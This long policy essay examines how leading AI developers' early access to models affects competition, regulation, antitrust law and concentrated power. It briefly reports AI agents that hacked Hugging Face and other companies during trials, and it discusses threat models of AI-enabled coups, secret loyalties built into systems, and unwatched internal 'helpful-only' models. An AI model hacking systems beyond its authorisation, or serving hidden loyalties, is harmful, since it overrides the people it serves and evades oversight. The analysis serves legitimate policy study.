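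The audit slows smaller companies more. The example assumes that the leader spends $10 billion a year on research and the rival $1 billion, and that research slows in proportion to the share of the budget spent on the audit. The leader then slows by 0.5 per cent and the rival by 5 per cent. A start-up with a research budget of $100 million would slow by half and fall a further six months behind every year.

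The table leaves out another effect of testing before release. If a developer can use its model internally during the tests, its research continues while fast followers wait longer for a new model to distil or rent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. By this estimate, learning from American work roughly halves the gap. ChinaTalk concludes that holding models back before release would probably preserve the American lead and might even widen it. The delay would also hold back an American start-up that depends on renting the best model.

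### Which kind of rule each proposal resembles

Pachocki's plan is a series of limits. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's own test text, where lower scores are better, and it scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki says that OpenAI's results in mathematics became groundbreaking at about 0.76. A limit there would give Microsoft a chance to catch up. A limit at 0.70, near where Pachocki expects the next large change in ability, would not help Microsoft until OpenAI reached it.

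Much also depends on who has to reach the safety milestone. If the whole industry must wait until the science of monitoring advances, followers catch up in the meantime. If each company may continue once its own models meet the standard, the developer with the largest safety team will probably be the first to continue. A company that has invested in safety deserves some reward for it, but under this rule the ceiling would close the gap only briefly.

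Amodei's second step, an agreed limit on the rate of progress, resembles the equal speed limit. The waiting period in his November essay is harder to classify because its effect depends on what counts as the frontier. If every developer has to wait before using its own best new model, followers slow down along with the leader. If the wait applies only to models that are ahead of everyone else's, only the leader slows down, and it loses part of the advantage of early access.

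A required wait before developers use a new model to build better ones could remove a large part of their head start. If a 90-day wait had started when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, they could have used it to build better models for only 15 of the 105 days before the public got Fable 5. Under the same rule, Anthropic's researchers at the end of October could have used only the July model, the oldest of the three newest in METR's assessment, to develop new ones, and they would have lost the extra speed from the two later models. With Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, its staff would still have had 91 of the 105 days with Mythos Preview.

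A leader could respond by releasing each model immediately. Its rivals could then use the model for research before its maker could, unless the law also made them wait. This would be close to Howard's rule, but only for the first two or three months after each release.

Kaplan's list combines this kind of delay with audits. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes another speed limit, a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable, with outsiders auditing the company's logs. In the paper's illustration, the share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. By Greenblatt's formula, with research labour unchanged, that would slow progress by about 42 per cent. The rule would preserve the order of the companies, because 20 per cent of a large stock of chips is more than 20 per cent of a small one. It would even help the leader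 commercially if the leader used the chips freed from research to serve customers. Dean and Larsen also discuss how to restrict the rule to companies at the frontier, which would let smaller ones catch up.

Amodei's June proposal is the clearest case of a licence, and it would be hardest on developers of open-weight models. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but an open release can't be reversed once people have downloaded the model. A regulator would therefore have to be stricter before an open release than before a closed one. Safety could justify this, but it would hinder the developers whose models any other company can build on for free.

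### Who crosses the thresholds

The California and New York laws place their heaviest duties on companies that are already large, so they don't fit the simplest version of the charge that leading developers are pulling up the ladder. California's SB 53 reserves those duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. They must publish a safety framework and report on their assessments of catastrophic risk. A company that trains a model of that size but falls below the revenue threshold has lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A typical start-up has no compliance costs under either law.

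Compliance costs are highest relative to revenue for companies just above the threshold. If complying cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on it, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. That might slightly discourage a growing company, but it would hardly keep it out of the market. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

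Anthropic's own framework sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. It therefore covers more of Anthropic's own models, most of which from 2026 fall below California's figure. With the higher threshold, a law that looked only at operations could miss an efficient leader and cover a less efficient rival that needed a larger training run to reach the same ability. Anthropic's choice of the lower figure therefore counts against the charge of capture.

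The other change supports the critics. Because the framework also covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, it would apply to a well-funded newcomer before the newcomer had sold anything. California's revenue threshold would leave that newcomer with the lighter duties. Such companies are the most likely to challenge the leaders, though they can afford an audit. A slow or unpredictable regulator is a bigger risk to them, since a model may be out of date by the time they get permission to sell it.

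### Rivals in China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so a ceiling in the United States alone would let them catch up and then move ahead. To hold them back, Amodei supports tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation and the theft of models. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as wanting to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible" while the democracies pace. His plan therefore openly tries to preserve a lead over Chinese companies. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of seeking to curb China through "regulatory monopolies", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

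Qian objects that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down comfortably, but none had a clear number. If the number keeps rising, the restrictions on China will take effect without the slowdown at home.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States already has a large enough lead to slow down. It cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones and that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so at that rate giving up half of the computing power would shorten the lead by about three months. Restrictions on research would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would end it.

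### When a government takes the lead away or shares it

Leading developers don't control how a government uses its powers. In June 2026, for example, an executive order from President Trump asked developers for new models 30 days before general release. This gives the state a share of a developer's head start, since its security agencies can look for dangerous abilities, or use them, before the public can. The order does little to shrink the developer's own advantage, because the 30 days can largely overlap with the time developers already spend on tests. OpenAI was already using GPT-6 Astra internally a month before its release.

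The Commerce Department's export-control directive was much more disruptive. Anthropic had sold Fable 5, the strongest public model, for three days when it withdrew the model on 12 June. Customers could not use it again until the end of the month, and in the meantime Anthropic had to sell an older model while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A ban on selling a model removes a company's lead in the market, but not its lead in research unless the ban also covers internal use. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block internal use, according to Hot Air, which would give regulators more power over a leader's head start than the June directive did.

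Trump's allies in the technology industry disagree about how much the government should restrain AI. David Sacks criticised the warnings about open-weight models. Elon Musk, who worked for the administration in 2025 and owns a competing developer, xAI, backed Amodei's call for pacing in September, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

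Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the agreement relies mainly on self-regulation and that Trump called it "morally binding". All six companies were already large, and no start-up signed. The signatories agreed to establish standards and best practices, which later laws might copy, though the accord itself can't force newcomers out.

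Le Pogam also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. That overlooks the June essay's proposal to limit the power to block models to four named risks and add protections against political favouritism. However, those limits would not apply to export-control powers, which the administration used against Fable 5. An official who wanted to favour one developer could still use export controls to take a rival's model off the market.

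## What competition law says

Competition law already lets governments act against leading developers that abuse a strong market position or agree with each other not to compete. A rival that loses access to a model can complain to a regulator, and in the United States it can sue for three times its losses. The rival would probably lose at present, mainly because several developers sell models of similar ability. Developers that agree to slow down together run a more immediate legal risk.

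### The freedom to choose customers

In the United States and the European Union, a company may usually sell to whomever it likes. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in 1919, in a case about the soap maker Colgate, but made an exception for a company that aims to create or keep a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolising a market. A plaintiff must prove that a company can control prices or keep competitors out, and that it gained or kept this power by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position.

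A refusal to deal is a dominant firm's refusal to supply a rival. The firm can refuse by turning down a first request, ending an existing arrangement or offering terms that no rival could accept.

A developer can have the best model without having market power. American courts rarely find a monopoly where a company has less than half of the market, and they often look for two-thirds or more. On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies (*Application of Article 102 TFEU*). Under them, dominance is possible but generally unlikely below a 40 per cent share (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies*, 2026). Three developers with equal sales would each have a third of the market, which is below all of these levels. A plaintiff could argue for a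 narrower market, such as models for programming agents, in which one developer has a larger share. But courts also look for power that lasts, and by September customers could rent several models that matched or nearly matched Fable 5.

EU law also covers companies that are dominant together. A regulator has to show that they can follow a common policy, which requires that each can see what the others do and that they can punish one that departs from the policy. American law has no settled equivalent. If each leading developer separately decided to keep its best model private, rivals could therefore lose a great deal and have no one they could easily sue.

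### Aspen Skiing and Trinko

The Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint pass to all four. In the late 1970s Aspen Skiing ended the arrangement after Highlands turned down a smaller share of the revenue, and then refused to sell Highlands lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20 per cent to 11 per cent in four years. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against Aspen Skiing, which had turned away profitable sales without offering a convincing business reason.

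The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Trinko* (2004). Telecommunications law required Verizon to let competing phone companies use parts of its local network, and one competitor's customer complained that Verizon filled the competitors' orders badly. The Court found no monopolisation and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never chosen to share its network, and it did not sell the services in question to the public. The justices also reasoned that forced sharing could discourage investment and that judges are badly placed to set the price.

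Plaintiffs can still bring claims based on a duty to deal with rivals after *Trinko*. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026), a set of slides by Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, quotes a 2020 appeal ruling on this point. The judges rejected the cable company Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended all such claims. But to succeed, plaintiffs usually have to show that the defendant ended a voluntary, profitable arrangement, and some courts also require proof that it gave up short-term profit to hurt a rival.

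### Bronner, Microsoft and Android Auto

Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted Mediaprint, a much larger publisher, to deliver it through its home-delivery network. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice set three conditions for requiring such access. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it must have no objective justification, and the thing refused must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner had substitutes, because he could use the post, shops and kiosks. It was not enough that his paper was too small to pay for its own network, because he had to show that even a publisher of Mediaprint's size could not afford to build a second one.

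In 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for withholding technical information that rivals' server software needed to work properly with Windows, which ran on more than 90 per cent of personal computers. The EU's lower court upheld the decision in 2007. It accepted that the refusal could be abusive even if a few rivals survived in small niches, and that holding back technical development was sufficient harm, without proof that a rival would have launched a particular new product.

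The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 reduced the burden much further for companies seeking access to platforms. The energy company Enel had an app, JuicePass, that helped Italian drivers find and book charging stations. Google would not make it work with Android Auto, its system for showing phone apps on a car's screen, and the Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that such a refusal can be abusive even if the platform is not indispensable, provided that the dominant company built it for others to use and access would make the rival's app more attractive. Google could justify the refusal if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to build what Enel needed within a reasonable time, and could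 charge for it.

*Bronner* still protects a company that developed something for its own business and owns it. The Court confirmed this in December 2025 in a case about Lukoil's Bulgarian pipelines and fuel depots, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how much protection is left. Pablo Ibáñez Colomo argues in Chillin'Competition's *What Lukoil means for the refusal to deal doctrines* (2026) that digital companies can now rely on *Bronner* only where sharing would "fundamentally alter" their economic model. A Google lawyer comments there that Mediaprint already delivered a rival's newspaper, so Bronner would have won under the new rule. Luc Peeperkorn replies that the strict conditions had already stopped applying to companies that had given access and later ended it. Castillo de la Torre, a Commission lawyer writing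 in a personal capacity, thinks in *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (2025) that the fears about that judgment are overblown, and stresses what the company intended when it decided to build the platform.

### If a developer never releases its best model

An American plaintiff would have almost no chance against a developer that had never sold the model to anyone. The plaintiff could not point to an earlier arrangement, as Highlands could in *Aspen Skiing*, and a judge would have to set the price and terms for a product that was not on the market. The developer would also have a strong argument that it would have less reason to pay for new models if it had to share each one on completion.

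In the EU, a model that a developer trained purely for its own research would fall under *Bronner*. OpenAI's and Google's models are substitutes for Anthropic's. To win, a start-up would have to show that even a company as large as the leading developer couldn't train a frontier model, not just that it was too small to train one itself.

A developer that trained a model for sale and then kept it private would be more exposed to a legal challenge. A rival could argue that the model was meant for a service already open to outside companies, so the easier Android Auto test should apply. The developer would answer that every model needs safeguards before release, and that the Court allows refusals on security grounds. If the rival's argument succeeded, developers would have a reason to label their strongest models as internal from the start.

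### If it blocks rival developers

Blocking a rival from a model that everyone else can rent comes closer to *Aspen Skiing*. In August 2025, Anthropic stopped selling OpenAI access to Claude, which it still sold to others at published prices. A plaintiff would stress the earlier sales and the revenue Anthropic gave up, but would probably fail to prove market power, because OpenAI had comparable models and Anthropic was far from a monopoly.

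Whether the limit on Fable 5 ended an existing supply is a harder question. Anthropic could argue that it ended nothing, because it had never offered that model's unrestricted help with frontier development. A rival would reply that earlier Claude models had helped with the same work and that Anthropic weakened the help only when it became more valuable. The rival could also cite Anthropic's name for the measures, "competitive use safeguards", as evidence that safety was a pretext.

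The Android Auto test would suit such a rival much better, since Anthropic built its service for outside companies to use. *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a dominant company which opens an asset and later hinders particular users is likely to be acting unlawfully. Good substitutes would not rule out a finding of abuse because, as Castillo de la Torre notes, the Court held that abuse cannot depend on competitors' ability to soften the effects. But the same substitutes would make it hard to prove that Anthropic was dominant in the first place.

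If a regulator proved dominance, the case would depend on Anthropic's justification. In Android Auto, the Court discussed the security of Google's own platform, whereas Anthropic fears what a careless rival might build. In 1991 the EU's lower court rejected a related defence from Hilti, which makes nail guns. Hilti had restricted supplies of cartridges to customers who wanted to use other companies' nails, and said that those nails were unsafe. The judges answered that a dominant company should leave it to the authorities to remove dangerous products. Anthropic could reply that safety laws already covered nails, while few laws yet control how companies build frontier models. Measures against distillation would be easier to defend, because they protect Anthropic's own investment.

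Secrecy would count against a developer. *AI Neutrality* (2026) argues that a dominant model provider could hold a "kill switch" over customers that become competitors, or slow their service in ways that are harder to detect. Fable 5's hidden limit worked this way for a day or two.

### If it favours its own products

American law has no general rule against a company favouring its own products. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law-review article, proposes amending the Sherman Act, partly on the prediction that companies already dominant in neighbouring markets will win in AI. EU law is stricter. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for placing its own shopping service above competitors' in search results, and did not require proof that a place in those results was indispensable to them.

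EU and US law differ most clearly on pricing. Suppose a developer charges $30 for the tokens that a typical programmer uses in a month, and sells its own coding tool, with the same usage included, for $25. A rival that rents the model for its own tool and matches that price loses at least $5 a month on each typical customer, however well it is run. Lawyers call this a margin squeeze. In the EU, a margin squeeze by a dominant company can be illegal even if its supply is not indispensable to rivals. The US Supreme Court rejected a margin squeeze claim in a 2009 case about internet access, where the supplier had no antitrust duty to supply its rivals and its retail price was not unlawfully low.

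Companies that paid for Claude by the token to run coding tools that competed with Claude Code could make this complaint if Anthropic were dominant. They would need evidence of how many tokens Anthropic's subscribers used, since a flat-rate plan may include far more than the average customer uses.

Anthropic's scanner, Claude Security, raises a question about equal treatment because it runs on a Mythos model that rival scanners can use only after vetting. Anthropic could justify the vetting if it held competitors to the same published standards as other customers and processed their applications as quickly. Delaying competitors until its own product was established would be much harder to defend. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines deal separately with margin squeeze, access restrictions, refusal to supply and more favourable treatment, so a regulator could choose whichever fitted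 the facts best.

The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* compares how Anthropic treats its customers with how Microsoft and Google, which American courts have found to be illegal monopolists, treated theirs. Microsoft had more than 90 per cent of its market and Google about 90 per cent of searches, so the comparison shows what would be illegal if Anthropic became as dominant. Anthropic could reach that position faster than companies in earlier industries did. The Decoder reported in June that its annualised revenue had grown fivefold in five months to nearly $50 billion, overtaking OpenAI's.

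### Raising rivals' costs

A company can hurt competition without driving anyone out of the market. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose the leader can make a product for $6 and its rivals for $10, and competition among the rivals keeps the price at $10. If the leader does something that adds $1 to the rivals' costs, they can stay in business, but the price rises to $11. Customers then pay 10 per cent more, and the leader's profit on each sale grows from $4 to $5. The tactic is profitable if it costs the leader less than $1 a sale.

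This is cheaper than predatory pricing, in which a company loses money now in the hope of charging more once its rivals have gone. Limits on frontier model development could be cheaper still. By Anthropic's estimate, its original limit affected so little traffic that it would have cost almost no revenue. Yet a limit of this kind could slow a rival's research by about 5 per cent, according to the earlier rough estimate based on Greenblatt's formula for how progress depends on labour and computing power.

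A leader can raise its rivals' costs only up to the price of the next-best substitute, so limiting access works much better as a tactic if all the strong suppliers do it. A plaintiff would also have to show that the higher costs let the leader raise prices or weaken competition in some other way. A court would not count a rival's difficulty in matching a better product as harm to competition.

American courts don't treat raising rivals' costs as an offence of its own, though a plaintiff can use it to explain how a monopolist excluded others. In Android Auto, the Court of Justice's ruling covered conduct capable of "obstructing or delaying" a potential competitor's product, which is close to the idea of raising rivals' costs. A few weeks' delay matters more in frontier AI than in most markets, but a legal remedy takes much longer. In Android Auto, Enel launched its app in 2018 and the Court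 ruled in 2025.

### Whether non-compete terms hold up

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that courts would enforce contract clauses that developers use to limit rivals. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, posted in late 2024, they observed that developers had suspended accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction.

A licence normally permits copying that the law would otherwise forbid, and Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers may have nothing to license. American copyright protects what human authors create, so a model's answers mostly fall outside it, and they think the weights probably do too. A developer can still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and some courts have recently applied this rule broadly. Laws against hacking and breaking digital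 locks give developers little help. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses, because public policy favours competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

Other courts have enforced licence terms on material that copyright didn't protect, so a developer would not necessarily lose. But its contract binds only its customers, so it wouldn't cover a company that trains on Claude's answers after someone else has posted them online. California has a rule against employee non-competes, but in 2020 the state's supreme court held that judges should weigh the benefits and harms of such restrictions in contracts between businesses.

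Since Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers have enforced these terms mostly by controlling access. Anthropic cut off OpenAI in 2025, and *AI Neutrality* reports that Anthropic later restricted xAI's use of its models through the coding tool Cursor. Classifiers that refuse requests make the contract less important, because Anthropic can use them without going to court. The weakness Henderson and Lemley identified still matters for outputs a rival has already collected.

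### Agreements to slow down or share restrictions

A developer may slow its own research whenever it likes, but an agreement between competitors to do so falls under section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if none of them has a monopoly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, as when manufacturers agree to produce less. If the restriction does not support a wider collaboration, it is automatically illegal, and the companies cannot defend it by proving that it did good. Otherwise, a court applies the rule of reason and weighs the benefits for competition against the harms.

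Safety is a weak defence in either case. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and in 1978 it argued before the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer would do better to show that an agreement helped companies to make products customers would trust. An agreement to share test methods and reports of attacks fits this argument well, but an agreement to limit how capable models can be does not.

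Amodei acknowledged the problem in September, when his pacing essay mentioned antitrust waivers. AI companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Kanter argued that companies don't need an exemption for genuine safety work because the law does not forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

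A less partisan objection is that an exemption is too broad. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of unnamed antitrust experts mostly rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety to justify standards that kept competitors out. The Justice Department can already review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to sue, which would suit a narrow plan for shared tests, but private plaintiffs could still sue. General guidance is missing. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* reports that the agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026.

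Dean Ball warned in June that Fable 5's hidden limit strengthened the argument that developers use AI safety as cover for monopoly. His criticism bears on the request for an exemption, which would require lawmakers to trust leading companies to restrict competition only as far as safety requires. It is harder to trust a company that has already weakened its product for competitors without telling them, even if it acted sincerely.

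AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September case in which private plaintiffs claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for pacing on the same day, but public agreement about policy does not prove that their companies agreed to hold back products. American law also protects companies that jointly lobby for legislation, even legislation that would limit competition. If Congress imposed a slowdown, each developer could obey without making an agreement with its rivals.

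Shared access programmes can raise similar questions. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports ProMarket's argument that Project Glasswing could breach section 1, because its members got a model that other companies could not use. The harm would fall mainly on security firms outside the group, while the benefits include finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which members have done. Anthropic has since opened applications, which makes the claim weaker than it was in April.

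### What regulators have done

The closest European case to a dispute over model access concerns WhatsApp. In January 2026, Meta stopped rival AI assistants from operating on the messaging service, leaving only its own. The European Commission accused Meta of abusing a dominant position by refusing access, and Meta replied that people could reach those assistants through app stores, websites and other routes, according to AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*. Meta then offered to readmit competitors for a fee that the Commission considered too high for them to pay. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (2026) reports that the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues, until June 2029 at the latest. The order shows that a regulator can act within months when a dominant company cuts off access it had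 previously allowed.

AP's *EU steps in to make sure Google gives rivals access* (2026) reports that the Commission also opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must give AI competitors "equally effective access" to features that its own services use. The proceedings fall under the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for the largest platforms in advance, so the Commission does not have to prove an abuse first. The EU investigations that OpenAI and Anthropic may soon face instead concern AI agents that hacked other companies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

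Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has warned in a discussion paper on AI agents that a few companies controlling the underlying models could favour their own agents or shut out those of competitors, according to the National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets*. Neither the CMA nor the European Commission appears to have opened a case over a frontier developer's decision to withhold a model or bar rivals from using it.

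In the United States, Ferguson's and Woodward's statements in September were about cooperation between developers, not about one developer's terms of access. In January 2025, the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers. American agencies usually keep investigations confidential until they bring a case, so their public silence is weak evidence that they aren't looking at access policies.

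## From a market lead to concentrated power

Some researchers think a large enough head start in AI could turn a market lead into political power. A company with a market lead depends on customers who can leave, but political power is harder to escape. Competition law protects a developer's customers and rivals, but it offers little protection to people who never deal with the company and could still fall under its power.

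For a market lead to become concentrated power, a small group in or around the company would need abilities that nobody else had, and would need to be able to use them without outsiders noticing. The group would also have to win over governments or bypass them. The rivals, courts, voters and employees who might restore the balance would have to be too weak or too slow to do so.

### The argument about exclusive access

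In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought start from the fact that seizing a country takes the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and the head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into systems that others come to rely on. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also fear that a few senior people could have exclusive access to superhuman ability in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, and use it to gather power until they could stage a coup.

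Early access to a model is most directly relevant to this last danger. A model that finds flaws in software is much less useful to an attacker if the defenders have already run it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that AI projects share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this argument about his own industry. *The Adolescence of Technology* asks what would happen if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world, and who might use them to seize power. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are strong in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. The companies run data centres, train the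 models and know best how to use them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He writes that they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so most of what a company would have to do to build the tools of an autocracy would be illegal, or at least very suspicious.

### What a company could do with a model nobody else has

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of how a temporary lead can bring a lasting gain. For six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its staff had a tool for breaking into major operating systems and browsers that almost nobody else could use. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misused it, but a less scrupulous company could have read a competitor's plans or a regulator's email. The advantage lasted about half a year, until Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched the model at attacking a browser. But an intruder can keep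 stolen files and hidden access long after others have the same tools.

A company that did this would be committing serious crimes, and victims sometimes notice. For example, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during trials, though nobody knows how many intrusions go undetected.

To persuade the public, a company would have to use a product that people already talk to. Amodei thinks AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users, and says the public should be alert to this. An unreleased model could help by planning the campaign or by training the public model to carry it out. Outsiders learned of Fable 5's hidden limit only because Anthropic disclosed it. The limit showed that a developer can make a model treat some requests differently without telling the users who make them. If a chatbot favoured one election candidate with everybody, users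 could discover this by asking a rival company's chatbot the same question, but they would struggle to notice a slant that varied from person to person.

A better model could predict share prices, but the profit from trading on its predictions is limited. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. As the company buys, it pushes the price up towards $110, so the last shares earn it almost nothing and the average profit is about $5 a share. Other traders may also notice the buying and follow.

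A company could probably earn more by entering other industries. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in late July 2026, argues that a developer's best strategy depends on its lead. A developer with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup. If several developers are tied, they should sell products built on their models, because competition will drive down model prices. A developer with a narrow lead, which the article attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic, may do best to keep its strongest models private and use them to build software that competitors can't match with older models. If this worked across many industries, a company could gain a great deal of economic power without a monopoly on AI.

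Research ability gives power more slowly. A company whose model designs a better drug or weapon still needs trials, factories and permits, which give outsiders time to react. AI research needs little besides computers, so a company could use a lead there to extend it. But the rough estimates from Greenblatt's formula suggest that a few months' exclusive access makes AI research perhaps 40 per cent faster, which helps a company in the market but doesn't put it out of reach.

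### Acting without outsiders noticing

Outsiders can learn about a model sold to the public from user complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' studies. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal model produces none of these signals. Staff with the right permissions can also change an internal model's instructions, and companies often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal version might therefore plan a blackmail campaign even if the public model refuses.

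For now, the company's own employees are the best safeguard against secret misuse. In November, for example, people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described them to Axios. Automation would weaken this safeguard, because a project that AI agents carry out has fewer human witnesses. If each person on a secret project independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 98 per cent with 200 people, but only 18 per cent with ten. These figures are only a rough guide, because real employees influence each other. Forethought's concern about replacing people who can refuse to cooperate applies equally to replacing people who can report misuse.

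### Governments as obstacles and as partners

Leading developers have some influence over governments. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). The leaders of several developers signed an accord on superintelligence with President Trump that relies mostly on self-regulation. But when the Commerce Department issued its export-control directive in June, Anthropic withdrew its best public model. A company that openly defied a strong government would almost certainly lose, because the state has police, courts and control over exports, and the company can't move its data centres out of the country.

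The danger is greater if a company and a government's leaders work together. The company would supply the AI, and the government would supply the legitimacy and infrastructure that Amodei says companies lack. His main fear about automated weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so that a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Stix and colleagues, mostly at the safety organisation Apollo Research, say governments may merge AI companies into state projects or take partial control of them, but they expect many of the same concerns about internal models to remain.

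The state's ability to intervene protects the public from a company acting alone, but it offers much less protection from this kind of partnership if the officials who would have to intervene are benefiting from it.

### Whether the usual checks would still work

People who doubt that any company could get this far can point to how many developers are near the front. Big Technology expects five, six or seven at the top instead of one or two. Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same famous conjecture within hours of each other, and the leading public models have similar scores. A rival with a model almost as good can find the flaws that an attacker would use, expose a propaganda campaign and give governments an alternative supplier.

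Amodei agrees that this balance matters. He argues that people can defend themselves against AI-enabled repression only with AI of comparable power, and he worries that the feedback loop in AI research could give the leader a "runaway advantage". He also notes that a balance between great powers wouldn't stop each government from repressing its own people. Similarly, several closely matched companies could all keep their best models private, leaving the public weaker than each of them, although a customer can change chatbots much more easily than a citizen can change countries.

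The other checks are slow. Enel waited seven years for the Court of Justice to rule on its app, and elections come years apart, while a lead in AI may last only a few months. This slowness matters mainly if the company can use a short lead to gain something that outlasts it, such as hidden access to government computers, a favourable law or a contract that makes the army depend on its models. Much of the disagreement about concentrated power is about whether a few months is long enough to do that.

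All four steps also have to happen. If each had a one-in-four chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 256. They probably aren't independent, because a company with unmatched abilities would find it easier to hide what it did, influence officials and act faster than the courts. If unmatched abilities had a one-in-four chance and gave each of the other steps a one-in-two chance, the combined chance would be one in 32. I made these numbers up, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But people who disagree only modestly about each step can disagree widely about the overall risk.

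### Altman's promise

OpenAI's Sam Altman has rejected the strategy of keeping the best models in-house. In a late July 2026 interview quoted by Big Technology, he said, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and added, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing."

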